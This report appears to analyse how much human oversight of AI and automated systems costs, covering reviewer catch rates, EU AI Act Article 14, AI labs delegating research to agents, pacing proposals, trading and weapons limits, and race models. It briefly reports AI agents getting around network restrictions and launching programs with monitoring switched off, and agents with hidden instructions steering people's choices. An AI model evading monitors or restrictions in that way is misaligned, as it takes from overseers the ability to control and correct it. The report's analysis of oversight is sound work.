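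Planted mistakes both reward attention and measure it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. The evidence that the reward works is mainly a proof by Yin and colleagues about rational workers who know the rules. The benefit for measurement is more straightforward. If a firm added one planted mistake for every 20 real requests, a reviewer who handles 11 requests an hour would see about 20 planted mistakes a week. That is enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 90% from one who catches 15%, but not from one who catches 80%.

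But planted cases also take up reviewers' time. In the earlier queue of 11 requests an hour, adding one planted case for every 20 real requests would raise the average time to clear a request from one hour to more than two. The firm would need to free some capacity first. It also has to make sure that a planted payment can't go out if a reviewer approves it, and that planted cases are realistic enough that reviewers don't learn to spot only the fakes.

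There is less evidence for rotating reviewers. Yu and colleagues recommend limiting how much agent-written code any one person reviews, but they didn't test this. In their data, reviewers who became more lenient towards one company's agent became about equally lenient towards others, so switching them to a different agent probably wouldn't refresh their attention, though moving them to other work for a while might.

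Regular practice without AI is the only one of these remedies that directly addresses skill loss. The World Economic Forum essay compares it to the requirement that pilots regularly fly without the autopilot. No trial has yet shown how much practice a reviewer needs to stay competent. The quarterly day without agents, which would test whether a firm can still do its own accounts, would provide some practice, but four days a year is unlikely to be enough for anyone who has to notice subtle mistakes.

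Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring reviewers is also workplace surveillance, and that managers may misuse the data to judge performance. A reviewer whose pay depends on a high refusal rate can raise it by refusing harmless requests.

### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in areas such as hiring and credit scoring. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

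Article 14 calls for oversight proportionate to the risk and doesn't generally require a sign-off on each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. There, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum.

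These duties don't apply yet. EU lawmakers postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, so regulators and courts will have to decide what "effectively" means. The World Economic Forum essay argues that the rules should require proof that reviewers can override the system when it is wrong, not just that a reviewer is present. A firm that plants mistakes and records how many its reviewers catch would already have some of that proof.

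## Where the human step sets the pace: AI research and contests decided in seconds

The delay from human sign-off does the most damage in AI research and in contests decided in seconds. An employee can take an hour to check a supplier's payment without doing the firm much harm. An hour may matter more in AI research, because agents help build the next generation of agents, so a delay now holds up everything that follows. Some contests, such as stopping a missile, are over before a person can finish reading the request for approval.

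### Three kinds of handoff

The leading AI companies are gradually delegating their own research to AI agents, which Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) call "handoff" in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. They work at Apollo Research, the AI safety company that tested Claude Code's auto mode. Research moves only as fast as its slowest stage, so once agents do most of it, the stages left to people limit the pace. Pistillo and colleagues conclude from Amdahl's law that each further step of automation speeds up research more than the last, and that holding back becomes a growing disadvantage, at least for a company in a race.

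How much a company loses by keeping people involved depends on what those people do. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish between handing AI the work, the review of that work, and the decisions.

Agents already do most of the work. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. A restrained actor has little reason to resist this, since it can let agents write all the code and still have humans make the key decisions.

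Review is nearly as automated. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people therefore see at most about 0.0001% of what agents do on the company's most-used internal platform. The volume of records explains this better than the need for speed, which can't be the main reason because people do most of this review afterwards, while the agents keep working. At ten minutes each, reading every flagged record would occupy about 420 full-time employees, which would be expensive but wouldn't slow the research. Having so few reviewers becomes a problem in an emergency. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, clearing them at the present rate would take about two years, although the company could presumably speed up.

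Human decisions are more likely to slow down research, where people still make most of the important decisions. They set the broad directions and approve the largest commitments, such as an expensive training run or the release of a model. Pistillo and colleagues expect this to change soon. They point out that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" here means that Claude does most of a task from a broad request while people supervise it, correct it and approve the result, so the figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A better example is an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and people only set the direction.

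Human approval of large commitments need not slow a lab much, because there are few of them. Suppose a lab has four such decisions for each new model, and each holds up all of its research for two days. If the lab would otherwise produce a model every 180 days, it keeps 96% of its speed. If it would produce one every 30 days, it keeps 79%. But a lab chooses experiments all day long, so if a person had to approve each one, that approval would soon be the slowest stage.

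Leaving the large decisions to people is only useful if they form their own views. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people relied on AI agents that had a hidden instruction to favour a particular option. The people chose that option 86% of the time.

### When chips set the pace

Faster decisions help a lab less if it then has to wait for its chips to run the experiments. Suppose that in each round of research, people at one lab spend five days reading results and choosing the next experiments, while agents at a lab that delegates fully do the same in minutes. Both labs then have to run the experiments.

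| Time to run the experiments | Full delegator's round | Restrained actor's round | Retained speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 6 days | 17% |
| 5 days | 5 days | 10 days | 50% |
| 20 days | 20 days | 25 days | 80% |
| 60 days | 60 days | 65 days | 92% |

It is hard to know which row describes a real lab, and the row that fits can change. If agents find a way to learn the same thing from a smaller experiment, both labs speed up, but the restrained lab falls further behind.

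Pistillo and colleagues accept that computing power limits progress. They cite an estimate by leading researchers that a company would probably make less progress than it does today if it had all the world's most brilliant people but only a hundredth of its current computing power. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI expects its overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent activity, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

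Measurements at Anthropic fit this view. METR estimated that the company is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Anthropic's engineers submit 5.1 times as many code changes as in December 2025, so a large increase in code seems to have produced a much smaller increase in progress. The estimate of progress is rough, though, and METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold.

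Suppose progress is proportional to the square root of research labour multiplied by computing power, where labour includes AI agents. With the same chips, a lab would then need 2.9 times as much labour to make progress 1.7 times as fast. If a restrained lab required human approvals that cut its labour in half, its progress would slow by 29% rather than 50%. The square root is only an assumption, and the loss would be larger if labour mattered more than chips.

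*OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a survey in which the median OpenAI researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power to keep its coding agents. The question was hypothetical, but researchers limited only by computing power wouldn't make that trade.

In October, agents working unaided completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the same OpenAI figures from November 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the increase doesn't measure the agents' improvement alone.

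At a success rate of 46%, AI would complete a chain of three tasks, each depending on the one before, without human help only about 10% of the time if failures were independent. So for much of this work, a lab that removed its people would make less progress, because they help finish the work as well as approve it. But the success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so this reason for keeping people may not last long.

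Judgement about what is worth pursuing may take longer to automate. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, distinguishes between predicting which small experiments will still work at scale and judging whether the improvement will have any value outside the lab. AI can learn to predict scaling from repeated feedback, but nobody can easily score its judgement of real value. ronbodkin's model predicts AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything in June 2027 if that judgement improves as fast as the other skill, and in February 2029 if it improves slowly. A full delegator can't avoid the slower path by dismissing its researchers, because its agents would make the same judgements badly.

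### The slow corporations

A thought experiment challenges the view that chips leave little to gain from faster researchers. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, imagine three companies with the same total amount of computing:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
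| Their ability | No better than the median at a leading lab | A leading lab's usual mix | World-class |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after agents have replaced its researchers. Its agents think 50 times as fast as people, so they complete 50 years of work in one calendar year.

Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's entire progress in a tenth of its year or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should bring a similar gain. Greenblatt and Lifland put that gain at ten times or more, with a best guess of 20. Anyone who thinks a limited supply of chips would prevent this has to explain why SlowCorp wouldn't do nearly as well as NormalCorp, or why more labour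 would stop helping at exactly the workforce's present size and speed.

One possible explanation is that large teams are harder to coordinate, which is why Greenblatt and Lifland give AutomatedCorp 50 times as many workers as NormalCorp but cut SlowCorp's workforce only to a fifth of NormalCorp's. Another is that companies may have balanced their spending on people and chips, as a farmer balances land and water. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows much less wheat, but a hundred times the usual water hardly increases the harvest. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much, because the computing power behind AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years without reaching the point where more of it hardly helps.

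However, the field had those 12 years to adapt. SlowCorp looks hopeless partly because today's methods suit today's mix of people and chips, and an ordinary large training run takes longer than the week SlowCorp has. A company that had always worked under SlowCorp's constraints would have found methods that suit them. It would probably still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody knows by how much, and the guess of 20 depends on that difference.

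Even a factor of 20 is much less than AutomatedCorp's labour alone would suggest, since it has 50 times as many workers, each 50 times as fast. So the thought experiment is consistent with chips limiting progress a good deal, as long as more and faster workers still bring some gain.

At 20 times the present pace, a year's worth of progress takes about 18 days. If people then stopped all research at AutomatedCorp for one day to decide what to do next, the company would keep 95% of its speed. If they stopped it for two weeks, it would keep 57%. One day would give them little time to understand a year's worth of results, so a well-informed decision would take longer and slow the company more.

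### Waiting before a new model helps to build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed laws to limit the speed of AI research. One goal is to prevent AI systems from building generation after generation of successors without human intervention or understanding. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait.

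Anthropic is trying a shorter version of this. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making AI more capable.

Such a wait gives people time to test the model before it influences its successor, though nobody has to approve anything when the wait ends. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how a legally required wait could work. It would start when the company sent an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model, and until it ended, the company could use the model only for safety testing. The minimum might start at ten days and rise to 90.

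A fixed wait slows research more when new models arrive more often. Fourteen days is 8% of a 180-day cycle but 47% of a 30-day cycle. The slowdown also depends on whether research stops during the wait or continues with the previous model, as it does at Anthropic. The last column assumes each new model makes research 20% faster than the one before.

| Days between new models | Share of the cycle spent waiting | Speed kept if research stops | Speed kept with the previous model |
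|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 8% | 92% | 99% |
| 30 | 47% | 53% | 92% |

If models arrived every 30 days, a 60-day wait would leave the lab using a model two generations old, and the lab would keep 69% of its speed.

The AI Futures Project has modelled several such restraints. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives median delays for two milestones, assuming the waits apply throughout the transition to highly capable AI. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give a rough estimate for a cap on the share of a company's computing power used for research on making AI more capable.

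| Restraint | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on computing power | Very rapid, AI-driven progress | 1 year |

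The delays from waiting are short because the lab continues its research with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock (2026) give this explanation in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, which uses the same group's model. The cap delays progress much more. This fits the view that chips matter more than quick decisions, but the cap may also just be a stricter policy.

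### Six weeks that cost two or three days

Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a large amount of data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who calls the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

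Lifland estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's computer simulation of how AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Many of its inputs are uncertain, such as how good agents' research judgement is and how fast it improves, so the group runs the simulation with many combinations of values and takes the median delay across the runs.

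A six-week pause can set Anthropic back by just two and a half days because only pretraining stops. The company's other research continues, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes. Researchers can keep improving existing models through post-training, the later phase that teaches a model to carry out tasks, and can save any better pretraining methods they find for January. Losing two and a half days out of 42 implies that the company keeps about 94% of its usual progress. It may lose somewhat more at first, but if research later runs three times as fast, it can make up a week's lost progress in little more than two days.

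The result depends on how much further research needs a better pretrained model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pretrained models into an AI that matches the best human researchers. If that is wrong, the delay could be much closer to six weeks. Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low.

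This is encouraging for a restrained actor. If the estimate is right, Anthropic gained 42 days to work on security and alignment and gave up two or three days of progress. The commercial loss may be larger, since customers could wait six weeks longer for the next model. People who want AI development to slow down will see the same figure as a failure. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is similarly scornful of the 14-day wait, comparing it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

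### Trading: limits on what the machine may lose

A late decision still has some value in AI research, but it may have none in a contest that lasts seconds. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, studied races on the London Stock Exchange in which several firms tried to trade on the same price change. The races most often lasted five to ten millionths of a second. A firm that required a person to approve each order would lose every race, even if approval took only 16 seconds, as it did for the quickest group in Hossain and colleagues' study.

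Full delegation can be ruinous too. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital started using new trading software, but a technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, the faulty system sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Staff were monitoring the firm's positions, but the tool they used didn't raise automatic alerts. While trying to fix the problem, they made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly.

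The SEC's market access rule deals with this danger without requiring anyone to approve each order. Brokers must set credit or capital limits in advance, and their systems must block any order that would exceed them. By the end of the 45 minutes, Knight had built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If those positions grew at a steady pace, a $100 million limit on them would have stopped the system after about 40 seconds. If losses had grown in proportion, Knight would have lost about $7 million.

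European Union rules for algorithmic trading require staff to monitor trading in real time, with alerts that reach them within five seconds of a problem. The firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. It must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat automatically. When a strategy reaches that limit, the system switches itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.

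This slows trading very little. If ordinary trading hit a limit once a month and staff took half an hour to check and restart the system, a firm that trades six and a half hours a day would lose about 0.4% of its trading time. But nobody examines the orders below the limit, so the firm has to set the limit at an amount it can afford to lose.

### Missile defence: limits on where and at what it may fire

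A ship whose radar is 20 metres above the water first detects a missile flying five metres above the waves at a distance of about 28 kilometres. If the missile flies slightly below the speed of sound, it arrives about 90 seconds later. At three times the speed of sound, it arrives in less than 30 seconds. If eight of the slower missiles appeared together and an officer needed 16 seconds to approve each shot, the officer could approve only five shots before the missiles hit.

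Having a person in the loop doesn't help much if there is no time to investigate. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew got no identification signal from the jet, had about one minute to decide, and fired. The inquiry found that the system's criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad because they had to cover the many types in use worldwide. People could have worked out narrower criteria before the war, when they had more time, and that might have protected the Tornado better than giving the crew a minute to decide.

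The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that they approve every shot. New autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts from this approval supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as they don't select humans as targets. An operator must be able to stop these systems before they do unacceptable damage.

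The directive also requires an autonomous weapon to finish its task within the time and area its commander intended, or else to stop or ask for further instructions. An officer can therefore make the important decision before the battle, for example by switching the system on only when no friendly aircraft are expected nearby. That decision can take an hour without weakening the ship's defense. But it can go out of date within minutes if a damaged aircraft returns early, so somebody still has to watch.

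### Cyber defence: acting first where people can undo it

In January 2003, a self-copying program called Slammer spread across the internet. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute, and that Slammer reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. At the initial rate, the number of infections would have nearly quadrupled while someone took 16 seconds to make a decision. A defender who spent ten minutes finding someone to approve a response would have been too late for almost all of the vulnerable machines.

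Human intruders are slower but are catching up. The security company CrowdStrike reported that in 2025, criminals who broke into one computer took an average of 29 minutes to move to another. The fastest took 27 seconds. An employee could approve a response within 29 minutes, at least during office hours, but probably not within 27 seconds.

Detecting an attack quickly helps little if the response is slow. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which an agent got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. An automated monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the agent's run two and a half hours after that.

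The security catalogue published by NIST, the American standards agency, includes the option of a system that shuts itself down when it detects a violation the organisation defined in advance. NIST also tells organisations to consider whether such a shutdown would interfere with essential operations. Cutting a suspicious computer off from the network is a milder response, and it usually does little harm because a technician can reconnect the computer. Even if 99 of every 100 disconnections are false alarms that cost $100 each, the firm spends only $9,900 on false alarms for each real intrusion it stops. An automated defence can therefore disconnect a computer immediately and leave a person to decide what happens next, especially if the next step is to erase the machine. A hospital's intensive-care systems would need a different rule.

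In all these contests, the damage from a fault depends on whichever stops the machine first:

worst loss = the smaller of the preset limit and (loss per minute × minutes until somebody stops it)

Knight's system had no effective limit, so it lost $10 million a minute for 45 minutes. As machines get faster, the loss per minute rises and a human supervisor offers less protection, but a preset limit still works.

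AI labs could use the same method to keep people in charge of research without having them approve every experiment. For example, agents might run any experiment that uses less than 0.1% of the lab's chips, up to a weekly total of 10%, and need a person's approval for anything larger. Pistillo and colleagues already want companies to report how much computing power their agents can allocate on their own. Size limits would miss a small experiment with dangerous results, and agents might try to get around them. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched programs with monitoring switched off. The SEC anticipated a similar problem with traders, and generally requires brokers to keep direct and exclusive control of the limits so that customers can't raise their own. A lab would likewise have to enforce its limits through systems that its agents can't change, which may be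 difficult when the agents write most of the code.

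## Whether a small advantage is enough to make actors drop oversight

A lab's limits on its agents protect it only while the lab keeps them. One reason to expect the lab to keep them is that a well-placed human step gives up little of the gain from automation, so removing it should bring little benefit. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) express the same intuition that AI developers are less inclined to skimp on safety when doing so wins them only a small advantage.

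How tempting a small advantage is depends on what an actor could gain from it and what they would put at risk. A firm that pays its suppliers 10% faster than its rivals may earn nothing extra, while a trader who is 10% faster than other traders may win every trade.

### When restraint pays by itself

An actor that drops oversight produces more but loses whatever protection the oversight gave it:

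net gain = extra output − expected cost of the errors oversight would have stopped − expected penalty for breaking an agreement

The extra output from dropping oversight includes the wages saved on reviewers. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, and it is zero if the actor hasn't agreed to anything. When the net gain from dropping oversight is negative, the actor is better off keeping it, even without a rule or a promise.

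Take the firm that makes 10,000 payments a month and has employees check the riskiest 1,000. The checks cost $5,000, and their value depends on the catch rate:

| Catch rate | Losses the checks prevent | Net gain from dropping the checks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $34,000 | −$29,000 |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's trial | $9,200 | −$4,200 |
| 5% | $3,400 | +$1,600 |

At a catch rate of 50%, the firm should drop the checks only if faster payments are worth more than $29,000 a month to it, which is unlikely when most invoices aren't due for weeks. At 5%, it should drop them even if faster payments are worth nothing. Checks that catch little are therefore easily dropped, even though they hardly slow anyone down. Training reviewers to catch more also gives the firm's future managers a reason to keep the checks.

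The answer changes again if somebody else bears the loss. Suppose the firm's customers bear nine tenths of the cost of each bad payment. With a catch rate of 50%, the checks save the firm only $3,400 a month, so it gains $1,600 by dropping them, while its customers lose $30,600. If the firms in the industry had agreed to keep their checks, a $20,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection each month would be enough to make breaking the agreement unprofitable.

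Models of AI races differ on who a disaster would harm. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety move faster but bear the risk of disaster themselves. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users, whereas a nuclear power is less exposed to accidents with its own arsenal. If so, developers have some selfish reason to be careful, but only about the harm they would suffer themselves.

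Switching between arrangements can also be expensive. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) simulates a project that can pass back and forth between a human and an AI, with a cost for each handover. Complete human control gave the highest final quality and operating cost, complete AI control gave the lowest of both, and the learned policy fell in between. A handover cost gives actors a reason to keep their current arrangement, so it can deter a firm from dropping its reviewers for a small gain, but also from hiring them back later.

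### How much a 10% advantage wins

In a competition, the extra output may matter mainly because it improves the actor's chance of winning something. Economists often describe this with a formula that Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, traces to the economist Gordon Tullock. If one side puts in *x* and the other *y*, then

first side's chance of winning = *x*^*r* / (*x*^*r* + *y*^*r*)

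The result can also represent the first side's share of a prize that the two sides divide. The exponent *r* measures how decisive an advantage is. As *r* grows, the formula approaches a contest that the larger side always wins.

| Advantage over the rival | *r* = 1 | *r* = 10 | *r* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.2% | 52% | 62% |
| 10% | 52% | 72% | 99% |
| 25% | 56% | 90% | almost 100% |

A restrained actor that keeps 91% of its rival's speed gives the rival a 10% advantage. The restrained actor wins 48% of the time at *r* = 1 and less than 1% of the time at *r* = 50. The 25% row corresponds to the extra pull requests from Claude Code users who had replaced permission prompts with an automated check, assuming that removing the prompts caused the whole difference.

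Accountancy, law and medical care probably resemble the first column. Clients choose a firm partly for its location, price or reputation, and a slightly faster firm can't serve everyone. High-frequency trading is close to the last column, since the first order to arrive takes the trade even if its lead is tiny. Hirshleifer thinks military combat also rewards small margins, because an army gains enormously by going from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger. These examples are analogies, not measured values of *r*.

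It is harder to tell whether the market for AI itself is winner-take-all. Han and colleagues criticise existing models of competition for concentrating on winner-take-all races. Open and proprietary AI models already coexist, with different specialities, prices and uses, and such a market can support several developers.

Even in a mild contest, however, a small advantage can create strong pressure to drop oversight if the prize is large. At *r* = 1, a 10% advantage adds 2.4 percentage points to the chance of winning. For a $1 million contract, that is worth $24,000, which is less than a full-time reviewer's pay. For a market worth $100 billion, it is worth $2.4 billion, far more than any plausible saving on reviewers.

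The size of the prize matters less if the danger is losing the prize itself. Suppose an actor cares only about the prize, and dropping oversight gives it a 10% advantage but also some chance of a disaster that destroys whatever it wins. At *r* = 1, the gamble is worthwhile only if that chance is below 4.5%. The threshold rises to 31% at *r* = 10 and almost 50% at *r* = 50. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival state seemed unacceptable. By this arithmetic, they could do so without being reckless if they believed a slight lead would settle the contest and didn't care about any harm beyond losing the prize.

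Tullock's formula may also overstate how fragile restraint is. If both sides put in nothing, the smallest effort by either one wins the whole prize, so they can never both hold back. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative that depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio. Under his formula, the first unit of effort between equal rivals is worth *kV*/4, where *V* is the prize and *k* measures decisiveness. If *k* is 0.04 and the prize is 50, that unit is worth 0.5. If it costs 1, neither side has a reason to start. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) notes that economists can derive both formulas from general principles, so theory alone doesn't settle which one fits a given rivalry.

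### Leads that grow and leads that leak away

An advantage too small to matter this year can accumulate. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and the one that delegates everything to AI grows by 30% a year while the one that keeps human sign-offs grows by 27%. After ten years the first firm is 26% larger. The second has still grown almost elevenfold, so it has kept most of the gain from AI. But if the two then compete in a contest with *r* = 10, the larger firm wins 91% of the time, compared with 56% if they had competed after one year.

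Growth compounds like this only when output becomes an input, for instance when a firm reinvests its profits or a lab uses its AI to build better AI. Reading scans faster this year doesn't make a clinic read them even faster next year.

Copying, by contrast, limits the lead. If the slower firm closes a fifth of the gap each year by imitating its rival's products and methods, the lead levels off at about 10%. If it closes half, the lead stays near 2%. Imitation is easiest when customers can see what has improved, as with a feature in an app, and hardest when the improvement is a secret training method. It also has to happen before the contest is decided, because copying a patented invention or a winning weapon afterward doesn't undo the loss.

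Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers the extreme case in which every lab immediately publishes its findings about AI capabilities. No lab can then get ahead, and in Gan's model they all slow to the pace they would have agreed on together. Gan accepts that in practice labs release findings late and keep some private, and that foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

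### Races that trade safety for speed

Armstrong and colleagues work out how much safety competing teams give up when safety slows them down. Each of *n* teams has a skill level between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

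Suppose no team knows how skilled any of them is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those victories are now riskier, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution.

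| Teams | Range of skill (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

Giving up all safety adds one point to a team's score, which is a small advantage when skill ranges from 0 to 10. Two teams don't take it even if they are bitter enemies, so the intuition about small advantages holds in the third row. In the fourth row the advantage is just as small, yet each of 20 teams gives up half its safety. Each expects to win only one time in 20, so it has little to lose from making its own victory more dangerous.

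The second row shows why sharing the prize could help. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on this model to study the effect of having AI firms promise to share extraordinary profits. If the losers also benefit, they have less reason to mind losing, which lowers *e*.

In Gan's model, three labs share the risk of a catastrophe and compete for a commercial prize. Each decides what fraction of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. The race starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

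| | Length of this period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| The contest is twice as decisive | 15 months | 81% |
| The contest is half as decisive | 29 months | 49% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| All three follow the common rule that is best for them jointly | 69 months | 6% |

The contest in the first row is only moderately decisive. A lab that finishes a year before two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three finish together. Against a single equal rival, a one-month lead raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 52%. In this model, a slight advantage is enough to make labs take enormous risks, because the prize is large and each lab takes into account only a third of the danger it creates.

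Gan assumed, however, that labs behave this way. He set how decisive the contest is so that the labs would race at the assumed speed, and took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The comparisons between rows are more informative than the levels, but they also depend on those inputs. The model covers only how much computing power goes into research, so it can't show how labs would treat a sign-off that takes an hour.

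It does show that if one lab adopts the slow pace and the others don't have to, the others slow down only part of the way, and the total risk falls much less than under a common rule. Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to have little effect on speed for a similar reason. Six leading AI and chip companies signed it in September 2026 and accepted safety controls and audits, but it sets no limit on how fast they develop AI and has no penalties, so the last term of the net-gain formula is zero for a lab that speeds up.

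### The delegation and verification game

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, applies game theory to the people who use AI. Each of two users is either responsible, checking the AI's work when the task requires it, or delegative, accepting whatever seems good enough in order to produce more. Hila ranks four results for a user from best to worst:

- *T*: delegating while the other user checks
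- *R*: checking while the other user also checks
- *P*: delegating while the other user also delegates
- *S*: checking while the other user delegates

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each user does better by delegating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both check than if both delegate. If they play only once, it doesn't matter how much the payoff for delegating while the other checks (*T*) exceeds the payoff when both check (*R*). On this account, a user will delegate even if the gain is only one cent.

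Hila expects the population to settle into one of three patterns. In *delegation lock-in*, careful users stop checking because they can't keep pace with a majority who don't check. In *stratified assurance*, a minority keeps checking because it values accuracy or understanding. In *high-integrity provenance*, institutions require people to show where their work came from and how they verified it, and enforce this with rewards and punishments.

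The equation for lock-in gives the value to a user of a way of working:

value = quality of the result / effort + bonus for working the same way as others

The quality of delegated work falls once too many people delegate, because errors spread and people lose the ability to notice them. But delegation can remain attractive because it takes little effort and everyone else is doing it.

Some invented numbers show how much the outcome depends on the bonus for working as everyone else does. Suppose checked work has a quality of 95 and takes 20 units of effort. Delegated work takes 10 units, and its quality is 90 when hardly anyone delegates but 40 when everyone does.

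| | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone checks | 5.75 | 9.75 |
| One user delegates while the others check | 9 | 9 |
| Everyone delegates | 5 | 9 |
| One user checks while the others delegate | 4.75 | 4.75 |

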